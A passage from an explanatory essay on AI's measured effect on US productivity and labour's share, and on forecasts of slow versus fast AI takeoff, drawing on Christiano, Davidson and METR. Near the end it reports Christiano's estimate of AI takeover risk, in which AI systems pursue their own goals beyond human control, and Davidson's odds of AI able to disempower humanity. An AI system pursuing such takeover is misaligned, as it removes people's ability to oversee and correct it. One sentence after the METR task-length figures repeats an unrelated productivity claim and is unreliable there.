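| End of 2007 to end of 2019 | 1.5% |
| End of 2019 to mid-2026 | 2.1% |
| Year to the third quarter of 2026 | 2.1% |

The figure for 1995–2004, the computer boom, is a 2017 estimate by the economist Chad Syverson. The other multi-year averages come from the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026) and cover nonfarm businesses, which produce about three-quarters of GDP. Productivity growth since the pandemic has been 0.6 percentage points faster than in the previous business cycle, but slower than in the computer boom. At 2.1% a year, output per hour takes 33 years to double.

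Productivity grew faster in the latest quarter, at an annualized 3.6%, though only 0.3% in manufacturing (Newsroom America's *US Productivity Rises 3.6% in Third Quarter of 2026* (2026)). After these figures came out, the government raised its estimate of third-quarter GDP growth from 3.4% to 4.3%. If all the extra output came from businesses and hours worked were unchanged, productivity growth over the year would be about 2.4% instead of 2.1%.

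Part of the 2.1% may come from extra equipment alone. For example, if capital earns 40% of income and equipment per hour grows 2% a year, the extra equipment contributes about 0.8 points. Total factor productivity measures the remainder, but the official US series is annual and has no figure yet for 2026.

Other large economies show no sign of a worldwide acceleration in productivity, although the figures are older. The European Central Bank calculated in 2024 that output per hour in the euro area had risen 0.9% since the end of 2019, compared with 6.7% in the United States. China's official figures show output per worker growing 5.7% in 2023 and 4.9% in 2024. Europeans and Americans could buy the same AI models in those years, so the difference in their productivity growth probably has other causes.

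### Whether AI explains the American pickup

In a Federal Reserve staff paper published in November 2026, Carollo and colleagues think AI has contributed little to the recent pickup in productivity. They find that the pickup mostly began before generative AI spread and that AI's effect on total productivity is small so far. Its effects on jobs are small and mixed, they find, and mainly appear among people early in their careers and in a few narrow occupations. They still expect AI to have large and lasting effects eventually. Most of their analysis dates from June, so it doesn't cover the strong third quarter.

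The timing of recent productivity growth suggests that AI was not a major cause. Productivity across all US businesses, including farms, grew 3.0% in 2024 and 2.2% in 2025. AI became much more capable between those two years and more firms used it, so a pickup caused by AI should have strengthened. The slowdown is better evidence against a large effect than a small one, because four-quarter growth has varied between 2.0% and 3.3% since the start of 2024.

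Other explanations for the recent productivity growth don't involve AI. Indeed Hiring Lab, the research arm of a jobs website, describes the growth as a recovery from a slump that followed the hiring surge of 2022, when payrolls grew faster than output. Barr (2026), in *What Will Artificial Intelligence Mean for the Labor Market and the Economy?*, noted that job creation and labour force growth were near zero in 2025. When the workforce hardly grows, any growth in output has to come from longer hours or higher productivity.

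Some economists see AI's effect in the productivity figures. Imas first wrote in *What is the impact of AI on productivity?* that the gains in individual studies had not reached the national statistics, but reversed that judgement in March 2026 after a large upward revision to the productivity data. Erik Brynjolfsson, a Stanford economist, had made a similar case in the *Financial Times* that February. He estimated that productivity grew 2.7% in 2025, because output had held up while revised data showed far fewer new jobs. AI doing more of the work could explain this, but so could firms hiring too many people in 2022 and then stopping. The official figure for 2025 is now 2.2%, which weakens the case.

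Furman is between the two. He believes AI has begun to raise productivity slightly, but says the signs are debatable and visible only "if you squint". Carollo and colleagues could accept an effect of that size, so the disagreement may be over a few tenths of a percentage point.

### Industries that use AI most

If AI is raising productivity, the effect should appear first in the industries most exposed to it. The St. Louis Fed's *Early signs of AI-driven productivity growth in the information sector* (2026) finds that productivity in that sector, which includes software and media, has grown much faster since generative AI arrived than it did before, and much faster than in the economy as a whole. This is the most suggestive American evidence, but technology companies also hired heavily before 2022 and then cut jobs, which raises output per hour with or without AI. The sector is also only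 about 5% of GDP, so a rise of five percentage points in its productivity growth would add about a quarter of a point to growth in the whole economy.

Soto and colleagues compared broader groups of industries. Their high-exposure group combines information, finance, and professional and business services. The low-exposure group contains utilities, construction, transport, warehousing, and leisure and hospitality. Productivity has grown faster in the high-exposure group, but the trend in each group has been fairly steady, so most of the gap existed before generative AI. A boom confined to the information sector could easily go unnoticed in this comparison, because the other high-exposure industries are several times larger.

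A widening gap between the groups would be better evidence than a rise in the national average, because a recovery or a revision to the count of hours could also raise the average. It still wouldn't be conclusive, since these industries may have diverged anyway.

### Why large gains in experiments shrink

AI's measured effects on productivity are much larger in controlled studies than in national statistics. In randomized trials at three companies, Zheyuan Cui and colleagues gave an AI coding assistant to some of nearly 5,000 software developers. Those with the assistant completed about 26% more tasks, with a standard error of about 10 percentage points.

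Completing 26% more tasks in the same time means spending 21% less time on each. Estimating the effect on the whole economy requires multiplying this saving by the share of tasks that AI can speed up this much, the share of workers who use AI, and how often they use it. The table starts with the trial's result, but the other four percentages are only rough illustrations.

| Step | Assumption | Share of all working time saved |
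|---|---|---|
| Time saved on a task | 21% | 21% |
| Tasks that AI can speed up this much | 40% | 8.3% |
| Workers who use AI | 40% | 3.3% |
| Suitable tasks for which they use it | 25% | 0.8% |
| Saved time that goes into producing more | 50% | 0.4% |

Spread over the four years since ChatGPT's release, the last two rows come to 0.2 and 0.1 percentage points a year, both too small to distinguish from normal movements in productivity. The last step matters because workers may not spend all the time they save on more work, and The Economist's *AI productivity boom stalls despite GDP growth and rising generative AI adoption* notes that some estimates assume they do.

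People in this example use AI for only 4% of their work (40% of 40% of 25%). Even an AI that finished those tasks instantly would free no more than 4% of working time. Experiments carefully measure the gain on each task, but the total gain currently depends mostly on how widely people use AI.

The same arithmetic allows for very large gains later. If AI agents saved nearly all the time on 80% of tasks, and 80% of workers used them for 80% of those tasks, about half of all working time would become free. Output could then double if people found other productive work and had the equipment for it. If this took four years, it would be a four-year doubling of world output.

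Multiplying also assumes that gains on tasks add up. Soto and colleagues point out that writing code 10% faster won't necessarily make a software company 10% more productive if another stage of the work is the bottleneck. Rinehart (2026) testified to a US Senate committee that the quality of people's work can stagnate or fall when they rely too much on AI or use it for tasks it does badly.

### What firms report

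Surveys confirm that many businesses use AI, but only lightly. Ivan Yotzov and colleagues surveyed nearly 6,000 senior executives in the United States, the United Kingdom, Germany and Australia between November 2025 and January 2026. The American Action Forum's *Business Use of Artificial Intelligence* reports that 69% of businesses in the survey said they used AI. Yotzov and colleagues found that the executives themselves used it for an average of only 1.5 hours a week, which is just under 4% of a 40-hour week and close to the figure in the example above. More than 80% of firms reported no effect on productivity or employment over the previous three years. On average, firms expected AI to raise productivity by a total of 1.4% over the next three years.

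An increase of 1.4% over three years is a little under half a percentage point a year. That is between Acemoglu's low estimate and Aghion and Bunel's higher one, and far below what a takeoff would need. But the executives answered before the most capable agents were released, and few of them have special knowledge of how fast AI will improve.

Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues (2026) surveyed executives at typical US firms for *AI, Productivity, and Work* and also found widespread but shallow adoption. Executives reported productivity gains and expected larger ones, especially in finance and high-skill services, but measured gains were smaller than perceived ones. The gains came mainly from new products and higher demand, and less from cost-cutting. Some of these gains may not raise national productivity, because when one firm uses AI to win customers from another, its sales per worker rise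 while its rival's fall.

Counts of AI adopters vary widely. *Monitoring AI Adoption in the U.S. Economy* (Allen, 2026) reports Census Bureau data showing that only about 18% of US firms had adopted AI by the end of 2025. The Census figure covers use in the previous two weeks and includes very small firms, which adopt AI less often than large ones. Adoption counts are a poor guide to productivity, because a firm counts as a user whether one employee drafts emails with a chatbot or agents handle all its accounts.

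Companies also increasingly mention AI when they discuss productivity on earnings calls, according to the St. Louis Fed's *AI and Productivity* (2026). This is weak evidence, because executives know that investors like to hear about AI.

### The delays with electricity and computers

In 1987 the economist Robert Solow remarked that computers were visible everywhere except in the productivity statistics. US productivity growth rose only after about another decade of investment (Messer 2026, *AI is everywhere except in the GDP numbers*), when the microprocessor was about 25 years old.

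Electricity took even longer to raise productivity. Thomas Edison opened a power station in New York in 1882, but the large gains in American factories came in the 1920s. The economic historian Paul David attributed the delay to the way factories were built. In a steam-powered factory, one engine turned a long shaft, and belts carried the power to every machine. Early adopters saved some fuel by replacing the engine with a large electric motor, but they kept the shaft and belts. The larger gains came when each machine had its own motor, because owners could then arrange the machines in the order of the work and put up cheaper, single-storey buildings. Much of this change came only after the old factories wore out.

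AI may need a similar reorganization. A bank that gives its staff a chatbot but keeps the same forms, approvals and departments is like a factory that installed an electric motor but kept its steam-age shaft. Messer expects AI to take only five to eight years to show up in the data, arguing that each new technology spreads faster than the last. But Messer runs a company that sells AI, and two precedents can't establish how long a third case will take. Unlike electric motors, however, AI can help redesign the work.

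### The productivity J-curve

Reorganization can also distort productivity statistics while it is under way. Suppose a firm has 100 workers who make 100 products a week. It assigns five of them to redesign the work around AI, so output falls to 95 and measured productivity falls 5%. Statisticians count the five workers' hours but not the value of the new methods they are developing. When the redesign is finished, all 100 workers return to production and make 110 products a week. Measured productivity rises nearly 16% from its low point, though the firm is only 10% more productive than when it began.

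Brynjolfsson, Daniel Rock and Syverson called this path the productivity J-curve in a 2021 paper, because measured productivity dips before it rises. The amount by which measured growth understates true growth is roughly

*i* × *g*ᵢ − *k* × *g*ₖ

where *i* is unmeasured investment as a share of output, *g*ᵢ is how fast that investment grows, *k* is the share of income that the resulting unmeasured assets earn, and *g*ₖ is how fast the stock of them grows. Early on, investment grows quickly while the assets still earn little. If investment in reorganization is 1% of output and grows 50% a year, and the assets earn 0.5% of income and grow 40%, measured growth is 0.3 points too low. Later the second term becomes larger, and measured growth is too high.

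Earlier technologies did show this effect. The 2021 paper estimates that US productivity at the end of 2017 would be about 16% higher than the official level if unmeasured investment connected with computers and software were counted. Messer also cites a Census Bureau study that found a J-curve among early industrial users of AI.

But the J-curve can't be hiding a takeoff. For output to double in four years, annual growth would have to be about 15 percentage points higher. To hide that much growth, unmeasured investment would have to be at least 15% of output, even if it doubled every year. In the United States that would be about $5 trillion a year, roughly six times what companies spend on data centres, and most firms say they barely use AI. The J-curve could be hiding a modest effect today, which would make the modest-growth forecasts look too pessimistic for a while.

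### How to tell a delay from an absence

One explanation for disappointing productivity figures is that the gains are still to come. Daly (2026), the president of the San Francisco Fed, argues in *The AI Moment?* that transformations take time and that policymakers should look for early indicators. The explanation is reasonable, but it needs a prediction that could turn out to be wrong.

The most useful evidence would come from firms that adopted AI early. If reorganization takes time, a firm that rebuilt its work around AI three years ago should be more productive than similar firms that only bought subscriptions, and its lead should grow each year. If AI does not raise productivity, firms that have used it intensively for years will do no better than those that started last month. Researchers would have to compare firms that were similar before they adopted AI, because well-run firms tend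 to adopt new technology first.

This comparison can be made before the national figures change, and it could show large gains in software and little elsewhere. A national test will take longer. If most firms use AI for a large part of their work by the early 2030s and productivity still grows about 2% a year, it will be hard to believe that AI's effect on productivity is taking a long time to appear.

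### Labour's share of income

Employee pay and benefits were 49.6% of US gross domestic income in the third quarter of 2026. Gross domestic income is all income earned from production, including profits, and in principle equals GDP. International Business Times' *Workers Are Getting Their Smallest Share of America's Growing Economy* (2026) reports that 2026 is on course to be the first year since records began in 1929 in which workers receive less than half of gross domestic income.

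The Bureau of Labor Statistics publishes a different measure, which covers only nonfarm businesses and includes an estimate of what self-employed people earn from their own labour. It was 52.8% in the second quarter of 2026, the lowest since the series began in 1947.

Automation can lower labour's share of income. If a firm replaces a claims clerk paid $50,000 with software that costs $10,000, the $40,000 it saves becomes profit unless competition forces it to cut its prices. The $10,000 goes to the software company, which may have few employees.

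Cheaper machines can also raise labour's share, if people and machines are hard to substitute for each other. A standard formula makes the ratio of capital's income to labour's proportional to

(*K*/*L*)^((*σ* − 1)/*σ*)

where *K*/*L* is the amount of machinery per worker and *σ* is the elasticity of substitution between the two. Suppose workers start with 60% of income and machinery per worker rises tenfold. If *σ* is 1.25, their share falls to 49%. If *σ* is 0.8, it rises to 73%, because the work that machines can't do has become the scarce part of production. In an economy full of bottlenecks, labour's share therefore falls only if machines keep taking over new tasks.

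### Why the share fell in 2026

Labour's share was falling long before generative AI. Federal Reserve governor Michael Barr said in a speech that it was between 60% and 65% for decades after the Second World War and began to decline in 2001 (EconoTimes, *US labor share of national income falls to record low*, 2026). Phillips (2026), in *U.S. workers' share of national income falls to a new low*, shows that it has mostly been between 54% and 57% since 2010, and thinks workers' bargaining position has worsened markedly in the past five years. Economists have also blamed imports from low-wage countries, weaker unions and the growing market power of large companies.

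The latest fall in labour's share is steep enough to need its own explanation. Labour's share equals hourly pay divided by the value of hourly output, which is productivity (output per hour) times the price of that output. So the share falls when productivity and prices together grow faster than pay. The Bureau of Labor Statistics publishes data on all three for US businesses.

| Growth in | 2025 | Year to the second quarter of 2026 |
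|---|---|---|
| Pay per hour | 4.5% | 3.5% |
| Output per hour | 2.2% | 2.1% |
| Price of output | 2.4% | 4.7% |
| Labour's share (implied) | −0.2% | −3.2% |

Labour's share of income fell 3.2%, from about 54.5% to 52.8%. Growth in output per hour did not speed up, as it should have if AI had caused the fall by replacing workers, and total hours worked rose slightly. The share fell because prices rose almost twice as fast as in 2025 while pay grew more slowly. With oil above $100 a barrel, American oil producers could earn much more without paying their workers more.

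AI may still have lowered labour's share through prices and profits. Carollo and colleagues find that the AI boom has made memory chips and software more expensive, enough to raise overall inflation. Companies that design chips also earn very high margins, which lowers labour's share even if no firm has replaced workers with AI. Fear of automation might also make workers less willing to ask for a raise, though this would be hard to distinguish from the effect of an ordinary weak job market.

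Productivity probably mattered more in the third quarter, when it grew at 3.6% and labour costs per unit of output fell at a rate of 0.7%. One quarter isn't enough to show that the cause has changed.

### Nordhaus's tests for a singularity

In 2021 the economist William Nordhaus published tests for whether the economy was approaching a "singularity", in which improvements in computing make growth accelerate without limit. In his model, this can happen if computers and software substitute easily enough for labour, with an elasticity of substitution (*σ*) above 1. Then, as computing gets cheaper, firms use more of it, capital's share of income rises towards 100%, and growth speeds up because machines can be added faster than workers. These changes should appear in the data well before growth becomes explosive. Nordhaus found that most had not, and concluded that a singularity was not near.

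Current data allow at least rough versions of several tests and a check of the same model's prediction that wages will rise faster and faster.

| What should happen before a singularity | US data in 2026 | Does it fit? |
|---|---|---|
| Productivity growth keeps rising | 2.1% over the latest year, equal to the average since 1947 | No |
| Capital's share of income rises towards 100% | Labour's share at a record low | Yes, but prices explain most of the latest change |
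| Capital grows faster than output | Business investment at its highest share of GDP since 1982 | Perhaps |
| Computing makes up a growing share of investment | Data centres and their equipment are about 13% of private investment, and the rest has shrunk relative to GDP | Yes |
| People spend a growing share of their money on information | OpenAI's and Anthropic's worldwide sales equal 0.4% of US output | Growing, but tiny |
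| Real wages accelerate | Hourly pay after inflation fell 0.1% over the year to mid-2026 | No |

The results that fit the predictions mostly concern what companies buy and who receives the income, while those that don't fit concern how much workers produce and earn. A large investment boom would produce the same pattern without a singularity, and business investment was at least as high a share of GDP in 1982.

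Extrapolations of labour's share of income vary widely with the period used. The share fell from 66.2% at the end of 1960 to 52.8% in mid-2026, or about 0.2 points a year. At that pace it would take 160 years to reach 20%, but at the pace of the latest year it would take 19. The 19-year figure assumes that a jump in prices continues for two decades, which can't happen without wages catching up.

The tests also assume that AI's economic effects build gradually. Yudkowsky would expect all of them to look normal until shortly before the decisive system arrived, so negative results don't count against a fast takeoff. Productivity is the most useful test of the slow-takeoff view. Companies can invest heavily in AI because they hope it will succeed, and profits can rise because of oil, but output per hour can't keep accelerating for years unless people or machines are producing more.

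## Is there time for a four-year doubling?

Electricity and computers were in use for decades before productivity growth rose. For economic output to double in four years before much stronger AI arrives, today's kind of AI must spread far faster than those technologies did, or AI research must slow down.

### An economy in two parts

The two-part economy in *A slow takeoff might still look fast* can show exactly where the boundary between slow and fast takeoff lies. Let everything except AI output stay constant at 1, and let the AI part, *x*, multiply by *r* every year. Total output is then 1 + *x*, and a year later it is 1 + *rx*. Output doubles over that year if 1 + *rx* = 2(1 + *x*), so the first one-year doubling begins when the AI part reaches

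*x* = 1/(*r* − 2)

If *r* is 2 or less, a one-year doubling never begins, because total output always grows more slowly than the AI part.

Four years before the AI part reached *x*, it was *x*/*r*⁴. Output has doubled since then if 1 + *x* = 2(1 + *x*/*r*⁴), so the first four-year doubling ends when the AI part reaches

*x* = 1/(1 − 2/*r*⁴)

Takeoff is slow if the four-year doubling ends before a one-year doubling begins, which requires *r* to be less than 3 − 2/*r*⁴, or about 2.97. In this economy, takeoff is therefore slow if AI output grows by less than a factor of roughly three each year, and fast if it grows more quickly. If everything else grows 3% a year, the limit rises to about 3.2.

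The last column of the table starts the AI part at $130 billion, the combined annualized revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic in November 2026, and sets everything else at $125 trillion.

| Yearly growth of the AI part | AI part when the first four-year doubling ends | AI part when the first one-year doubling begins | Which comes first | When the four-year doubling ends |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.1-fold | 1.11 | 10 | Four-year, by 3 years | Spring 2036 |
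| 2.5-fold | 1.05 | 2 | Four-year, by 8 months | Mid-2034 |
| 3-fold | 1.03 | 1 | One-year, by about a week | Early 2033 |
| 5-fold | 1.00 | 0.33 | One-year, by 8 months | Early 2031 |
| 10-fold | 1.00 | 0.13 | One-year, by 11 months | Late 2029 |

Even if AI output grew tenfold every year, the first four-year doubling would not end until late 2029. These dates could be too late, because revenue understates what AI produces. If AI's true output is ten times its revenue, the dates would be one year earlier in the bottom row and about two years earlier in the middle row.

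The two companies' combined revenue grew more than fivefold in the year to the third quarter of 2026, but at its latest pace it would grow only about two-and-a-half-fold in a year. The limit lies between these rates. Neither rate shows whether there is time for a four-year doubling, because that depends on how fast AI output grows when it is nearly as large as the rest of the economy, and today it is about a thousandth as large.

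### What the example leaves out

Some AI output replaces things that people would otherwise have produced. If half of it does, only the other half adds to the total. That half still multiplies by *r* each year, so the limit on *r* stays the same. The doublings come later, by about seven and a half months if AI output triples every year. Displacement changes that limit only if the displaced share changes over time. For instance, if displaced workers gradually found other jobs, AI's net contribution would grow faster than AI output, and takeoff would be more abrupt.

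Bottlenecks matter more. Adding AI output to human output assumes AI can replace people in everything. Suppose instead that output is the square root of the product of AI work and human work, as in the two-task formula with an elasticity of 1. Tripling AI work every year would then raise output by 73% a year, fast enough for a four-year doubling but never for a one-year doubling. With an elasticity below 1, growth would eventually fall to the growth rate of human work.

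A long reply to the post is evidently by Christiano, because its writer recalls once giving fast takeoff a 30% chance. He expected bottlenecks to slow takeoff considerably. One was AI's difficulty with long tasks, which would leave people in charge of any project lasting more than a short time, and he gave perhaps a 30% chance that this alone would make takeoff clearly slow. Another commenter thought that people and AI would depend on each other too little for the effect to matter.

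The example also assumes that AI output keeps growing at the same rate. When Christiano wrote the reply, he put revenue from general AI in the billions of dollars and thought AI output was more than tripling each year. He expected this growth to slow because investment could not keep rising so fast, and because computers and large experiments would not multiply as quickly as AI workers.

He also gave reasons why growth might speed up. Few people work on AI research, but AI companies could put half of their AI systems to work on it. Progress would then accelerate once AI could do the work of millions of people, long before it could do the work of billions. Doubling the number of AI systems also adds little while they are weak, but it could eventually add at least as much as doubling the human workforce.

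Christiano raised his probability of a fast takeoff to 40–50%, mostly in scenarios close to the boundary between fast and slow. He still gave less than 10% to a sudden jump of the kind Yudkowsky's side expects. He also thought takeoff would very likely count as slow if AI revenue first reached tens of trillions of dollars a year. If revenue reached only tens or hundreds of billions, whether takeoff counted as slow might depend on how one valued speculative investments in AI.

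### Davidson's measure: from 20% of tasks to all of them

In a 2023 report for Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organization, Tom Davidson measured takeoff by what AI can do, because AI could improve explosively while bottlenecks delayed its effect on GDP. His measure is the time between AI that could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks and AI that could readily automate all of them. He weights tasks by their economic value in 2020. "Readily" means that firms would profit from adapting their work to the AI and could do so within a year if they made it a priority, and that enough computing power exists to replace everyone who does the tasks.

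AI at the 20% level could add about $10 trillion a year to world output. Davidson put world output at $100 trillion and assumed half of it went to workers, so a fifth of their work was worth $10 trillion.

He estimated the length of takeoff by dividing a distance by a speed. The distance is how much more effective compute, the measure that GATE also uses, developers need to train the more capable AI. His best guess was 10,000 times as much, though he considered anything from ten times to 100 million times plausible. The speed is the sum of three growth rates:

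growth of effective compute = growth in software quality + growth in computing power per dollar + growth in spending

If effective compute rises tenfold every two years, a 10,000-fold increase takes eight years. Davidson then added more realistic constraints on human research, AI's help with that research, and uncertainty about the inputs.

| Version of the calculation | Time from 20% to 100% |
|---|---|
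| Simple calculation without AI helping | 8 years |
| More realistic constraints on human research | 12 years |
| The same model with AI helping | 5 years |
| Median of simulations with uncertain inputs | 3 years |

The simulations gave a 10% chance of less than about ten months and a 10% chance of more than twelve and a half years. Davidson's own median was also three years, and he expected superintelligence within a year after that.

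Astral Codex Ten counted sixteen main inputs to the model and about fifty others, many of them guesses. For most inputs, changing the value moved the date at which AI could do everything, but research still accelerated sharply. The acceleration disappeared if extra researchers mostly got in each other's way, or if tasks that AI could not do held up the rest. According to the blog, this required values that did not match other industries, though those industries may be a poor guide because none has had 100 million AI researchers.

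A three-year takeoff is shorter than a four-year doubling but could still pass Christiano's test. Output might start to rise before AI reached the 20% level, and AI that could do every task might take time to spread. Davidson's model leaves out deployment delays, but he separately guessed that AI would take about ten years to go from actually doing 20% of tasks to doing more than 95%, if people kept control of it. He also gave about a 15% chance that AI capable of disempowering humanity would exist before AI added $3 trillion a year to the economy.

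Davidson's median date for AI that could do all cognitive tasks was 2043, and he found that takeoff would be faster if such AI were easier to build. If it needed 100,000 times less computing power than his median estimate, the chance of a takeoff shorter than three years would rise from 50% to 70%. In *Updates from METR report* (Davidson, 2026), he wrote that AI was already much better at AI research than he had realized and was improving faster. In his model, an earlier arrival probably means less time between useful AI and AI that can do all cognitive tasks.

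### Evidence that AI research is speeding up

METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, measures the length of tasks that AI can complete, based on how long they take skilled people. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) found in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the length of tasks, mostly in software, that AI completes in half of attempts is doubling about every 3.6 months, or growing roughly tenfold a year. At its current pace, US output per hour would take 33 years to double.

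However, an AI that can finish a 20-hour task is not necessarily worth ten times as much as one that can finish a two-hour task, since an employer can often divide the longer task among several sessions. Still, the ability to finish longer tasks does weaken one of the bottlenecks that Christiano thought might keep takeoff slow.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) provides stronger evidence that AI is speeding up its own development. METR's staff spent eleven weeks examining internal data and interviewing about fifteen employees. They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025.

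The estimate rests partly on an index that combines many benchmark scores. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) puts the speed-up on this index at 1.9 (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other ways of analysing the data produced figures from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included other developers' models, the speed-up was 1.4. Anthropic's earlier models may have been better than their scores suggested, or its models may be less closely tuned to benchmarks than its competitors'.

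METR tentatively estimates that AI accounts for about 80% of the current speed-up (Lorica, 2026, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*). Outsiders cannot check this properly because Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most informative, citing the risk of helping other developers.

A doubling of overall progress would imply a much larger gain in researchers' work. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, estimated this gain from the published version. Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment. AI systems improve through better algorithms and more computing power for training. If only the algorithms are improving faster, their progress must have sped up by more than overall progress did, perhaps two to three times.

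Finding better algorithms also takes researchers and experiments. If the two matter equally and computing power for experiments is unchanged, the pace of discovery rises with the square root of the labour. Doubling or tripling the pace therefore takes four to nine times as much labour. Cotra raised the estimate to about ten times, because faster progress uses up the easy ideas sooner, and noted that Anthropic employees informally reported a roughly twelvefold gain.

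This is like giving every researcher ten days of work for every calendar day, which helps more than hiring nine colleagues for each of them. Cotra wrote that superintelligence could arrive within a year if the gains compounded in a simple way.

### Reasons to doubt a continued acceleration

*nostalgebraist's Shortform* (2024), a blogger's thread still active in late 2026, suggests another explanation for Anthropic's speed-up. OpenAI's models began to improve about twice as fast in 2024, when it introduced models trained to reason step by step. Anthropic's models sped up by a similar amount in late 2025. If Anthropic adopted large-scale reasoning training later, its faster progress may be a one-time change rather than the start of continuing acceleration.

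That explanation fits the timing well, and METR also thinks other factors were important in late 2025. The two accounts differ on why progress was still fast a year later. METR attributes this mostly to AI, but its reasons are redacted. The late adoption of a 2024 technique would not easily explain another increase in Anthropic's pace during 2027.

People may also remain a bottleneck, because AI is weaker at judgement than at coding. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new evaluations, and its staff considered none of them useful. It also reports that models did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. This is compatible with METR's finding about Anthropic, because a company could double its pace by leaving much of the programming and testing to AI while people still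 chose the ideas. But further acceleration would be harder until AI could choose them too.

Benchmarks may also exaggerate what AI can do in ordinary research. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared task lengths projected from benchmark scores with data on real work inside OpenAI and Google. For tasks that AI completes 80% of the time, the projections were 33 times as long as OpenAI's figure and 41 times as long as Google's. The gap with OpenAI's figure grew between June and October. This is good evidence against using benchmark results to measure economic usefulness. But it doesn't directly contradict METR's finding about Anthropic, which compares the company's pace with its earlier pace.

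### Chips, experiments and deployment

Researchers with AI assistants still need chips to run experiments, which could limit how much extra labour speeds up discovery. In the two-task formula, if research labour and computing power count equally and the supply of computing power does not change, even unlimited labour could only double the pace of discovery at an elasticity of 0.5. At the elasticity of about 0.67 in Davidson's 2023 model, it could quadruple the pace.

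If algorithms are improving two to three times as fast, the 0.5 limit is already too low. Davidson draws a similar conclusion from METR's report, which he thinks rules out the strictest bottlenecks that some economists have proposed. He still thinks a shortage of computing power could plausibly hold back research a little later. Some discoveries also depend on larger-scale experiments, which may be impossible without more chips. He therefore became only moderately more confident that AI research would keep accelerating after AI had fully automated it. Without that further acceleration, he expects full automation to make progress two to three times as fast.

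Deployment takes time as well. Moll and Imas argue that AI will affect GDP only after long and variable delays, and note that Anthropic's own economic model reaches double-digit growth only in its extreme scenario. Such delays are a strong reason to doubt that output will double soon, but they don't support the slow-takeoff view, because an AI company can use a new model in its own research without waiting for banks and hospitals to adopt it. The longer deployment takes, the more likely stronger systems will arrive before weaker ones have doubled output.

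A chip shortage is different because it slows research as well as deployment. How long the delay lasts depends partly on how AI companies use the chips they have. A company that expects to automate its research soon has a reason to use more of its chips for research and fewer for serving customers.

Slow deployment could also hold back research if AI has to learn from the outside world. *AI Takeoff* (ronbodkin, 2026) cites Tom Reed's argument that most of the data needed for superintelligence outside programming will come from using AI throughout the economy. If so, AI would have to be widely used before it became superintelligent in those areas, which would favour slow takeoff. According to Patel's (2026) introduction to the interview *Paul Christiano*, Christiano thinks that even a system trained entirely inside a data centre could be too capable for people to compete with or control.

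ronbodkin's model shows how much depends on hard-to-check work. It starts from the AI Futures Project's forecast, whose median date for AI that outperforms top experts is July 2027. The main change is that AI gets better much more slowly at judging whether a measured improvement is useful in practice. The date then moves to February 2029. Even so, the takeoff lasts only about a year and a half once it begins, so slower progress on judgement delays it without making it gradual.

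### How much growth would have to fit in

The table shows how fast world output would have to grow to complete a four-year doubling before stronger systems arrived. It assumes growth of about 3% in 2024, 3.5% in 2025 and 3.1% in 2026.

| Stronger systems arrive at the end of | Growth needed |
|---|---|
| 2027 | About 80% in 2027 |
| 2028 | 37% in both 2027 and 2028 |
| 2029 | 25% a year from 2027 to 2029 |
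| 2030 or later | 19% a year over the preceding four years |

The IMF forecasts growth of 3.4% for 2027. If the forecast is right, output would have to grow by 37% in each of 2028 and 2029 to complete a doubling by the end of 2029. Almost nobody who studies the economy expects that, so a four-year doubling has a realistic chance of coming first only if the decisive AI systems arrive in the 2030s or later.

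Informed people disagree about that date. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), the researcher Ege Erdil gave about a 20% chance that AI would speed up its own development enough to surpass every human expert before 2029. Kokotajlo put the chance above 50% and expected superintelligence in 2027. Erdil's median date for full automation is 2040, which leaves plenty of time for AI to spread, while Kokotajlo's timeline leaves almost none.

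Christiano now thinks the most powerful systems could come very soon. In November 2026 he opened his Hinton Lectures, a series on AI safety in Toronto, by saying that there is "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next 3 years" (quoted in Wells, 2026, *Driverless*). By a takeover he meant that AI systems pursuing their own goals would decide what happens on Earth and people could not stop them. He put the risk over those three years at "something like a coin flip" if development continued as fast as possible.

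In Patel's interview a few days later, Christiano put the chance of superintelligence within a year at about one in three if developers did not slow down. He thought the risk of a takeover in that year was closer to 10% than to 1%. His main worry for the very short term was that companies were automating AI development, as Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *On Dwarkesh Patel's November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*.

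Superintelligence within a year would almost certainly arrive before weaker AI had doubled output. This is an inference from the growth figures, not a statement by Christiano about his test. His latest known probability for a fast takeoff by that definition is still the 40–50% he gave in his reply to the two-part example.

World output could pass the test even after superintelligence arrived. In *Takeoff speeds rule everything around me*, Cotra (2026) suspects that many people who aren't very worried about AI expect it to match human abilities soon but to transform the physical world slowly. She proposes measuring takeoff by how many years of ordinary progress in fields such as batteries, materials and robotics would fit into one year once AI did all the intellectual work. If factories and power plants still took years to build, world output might grow by 3%, 10%, 25% and 50% over four successive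 years, then by 120% in the fifth. Output would more than double in the first four years, so the takeoff would count as slow even though superintelligence existed before growth began to rise.
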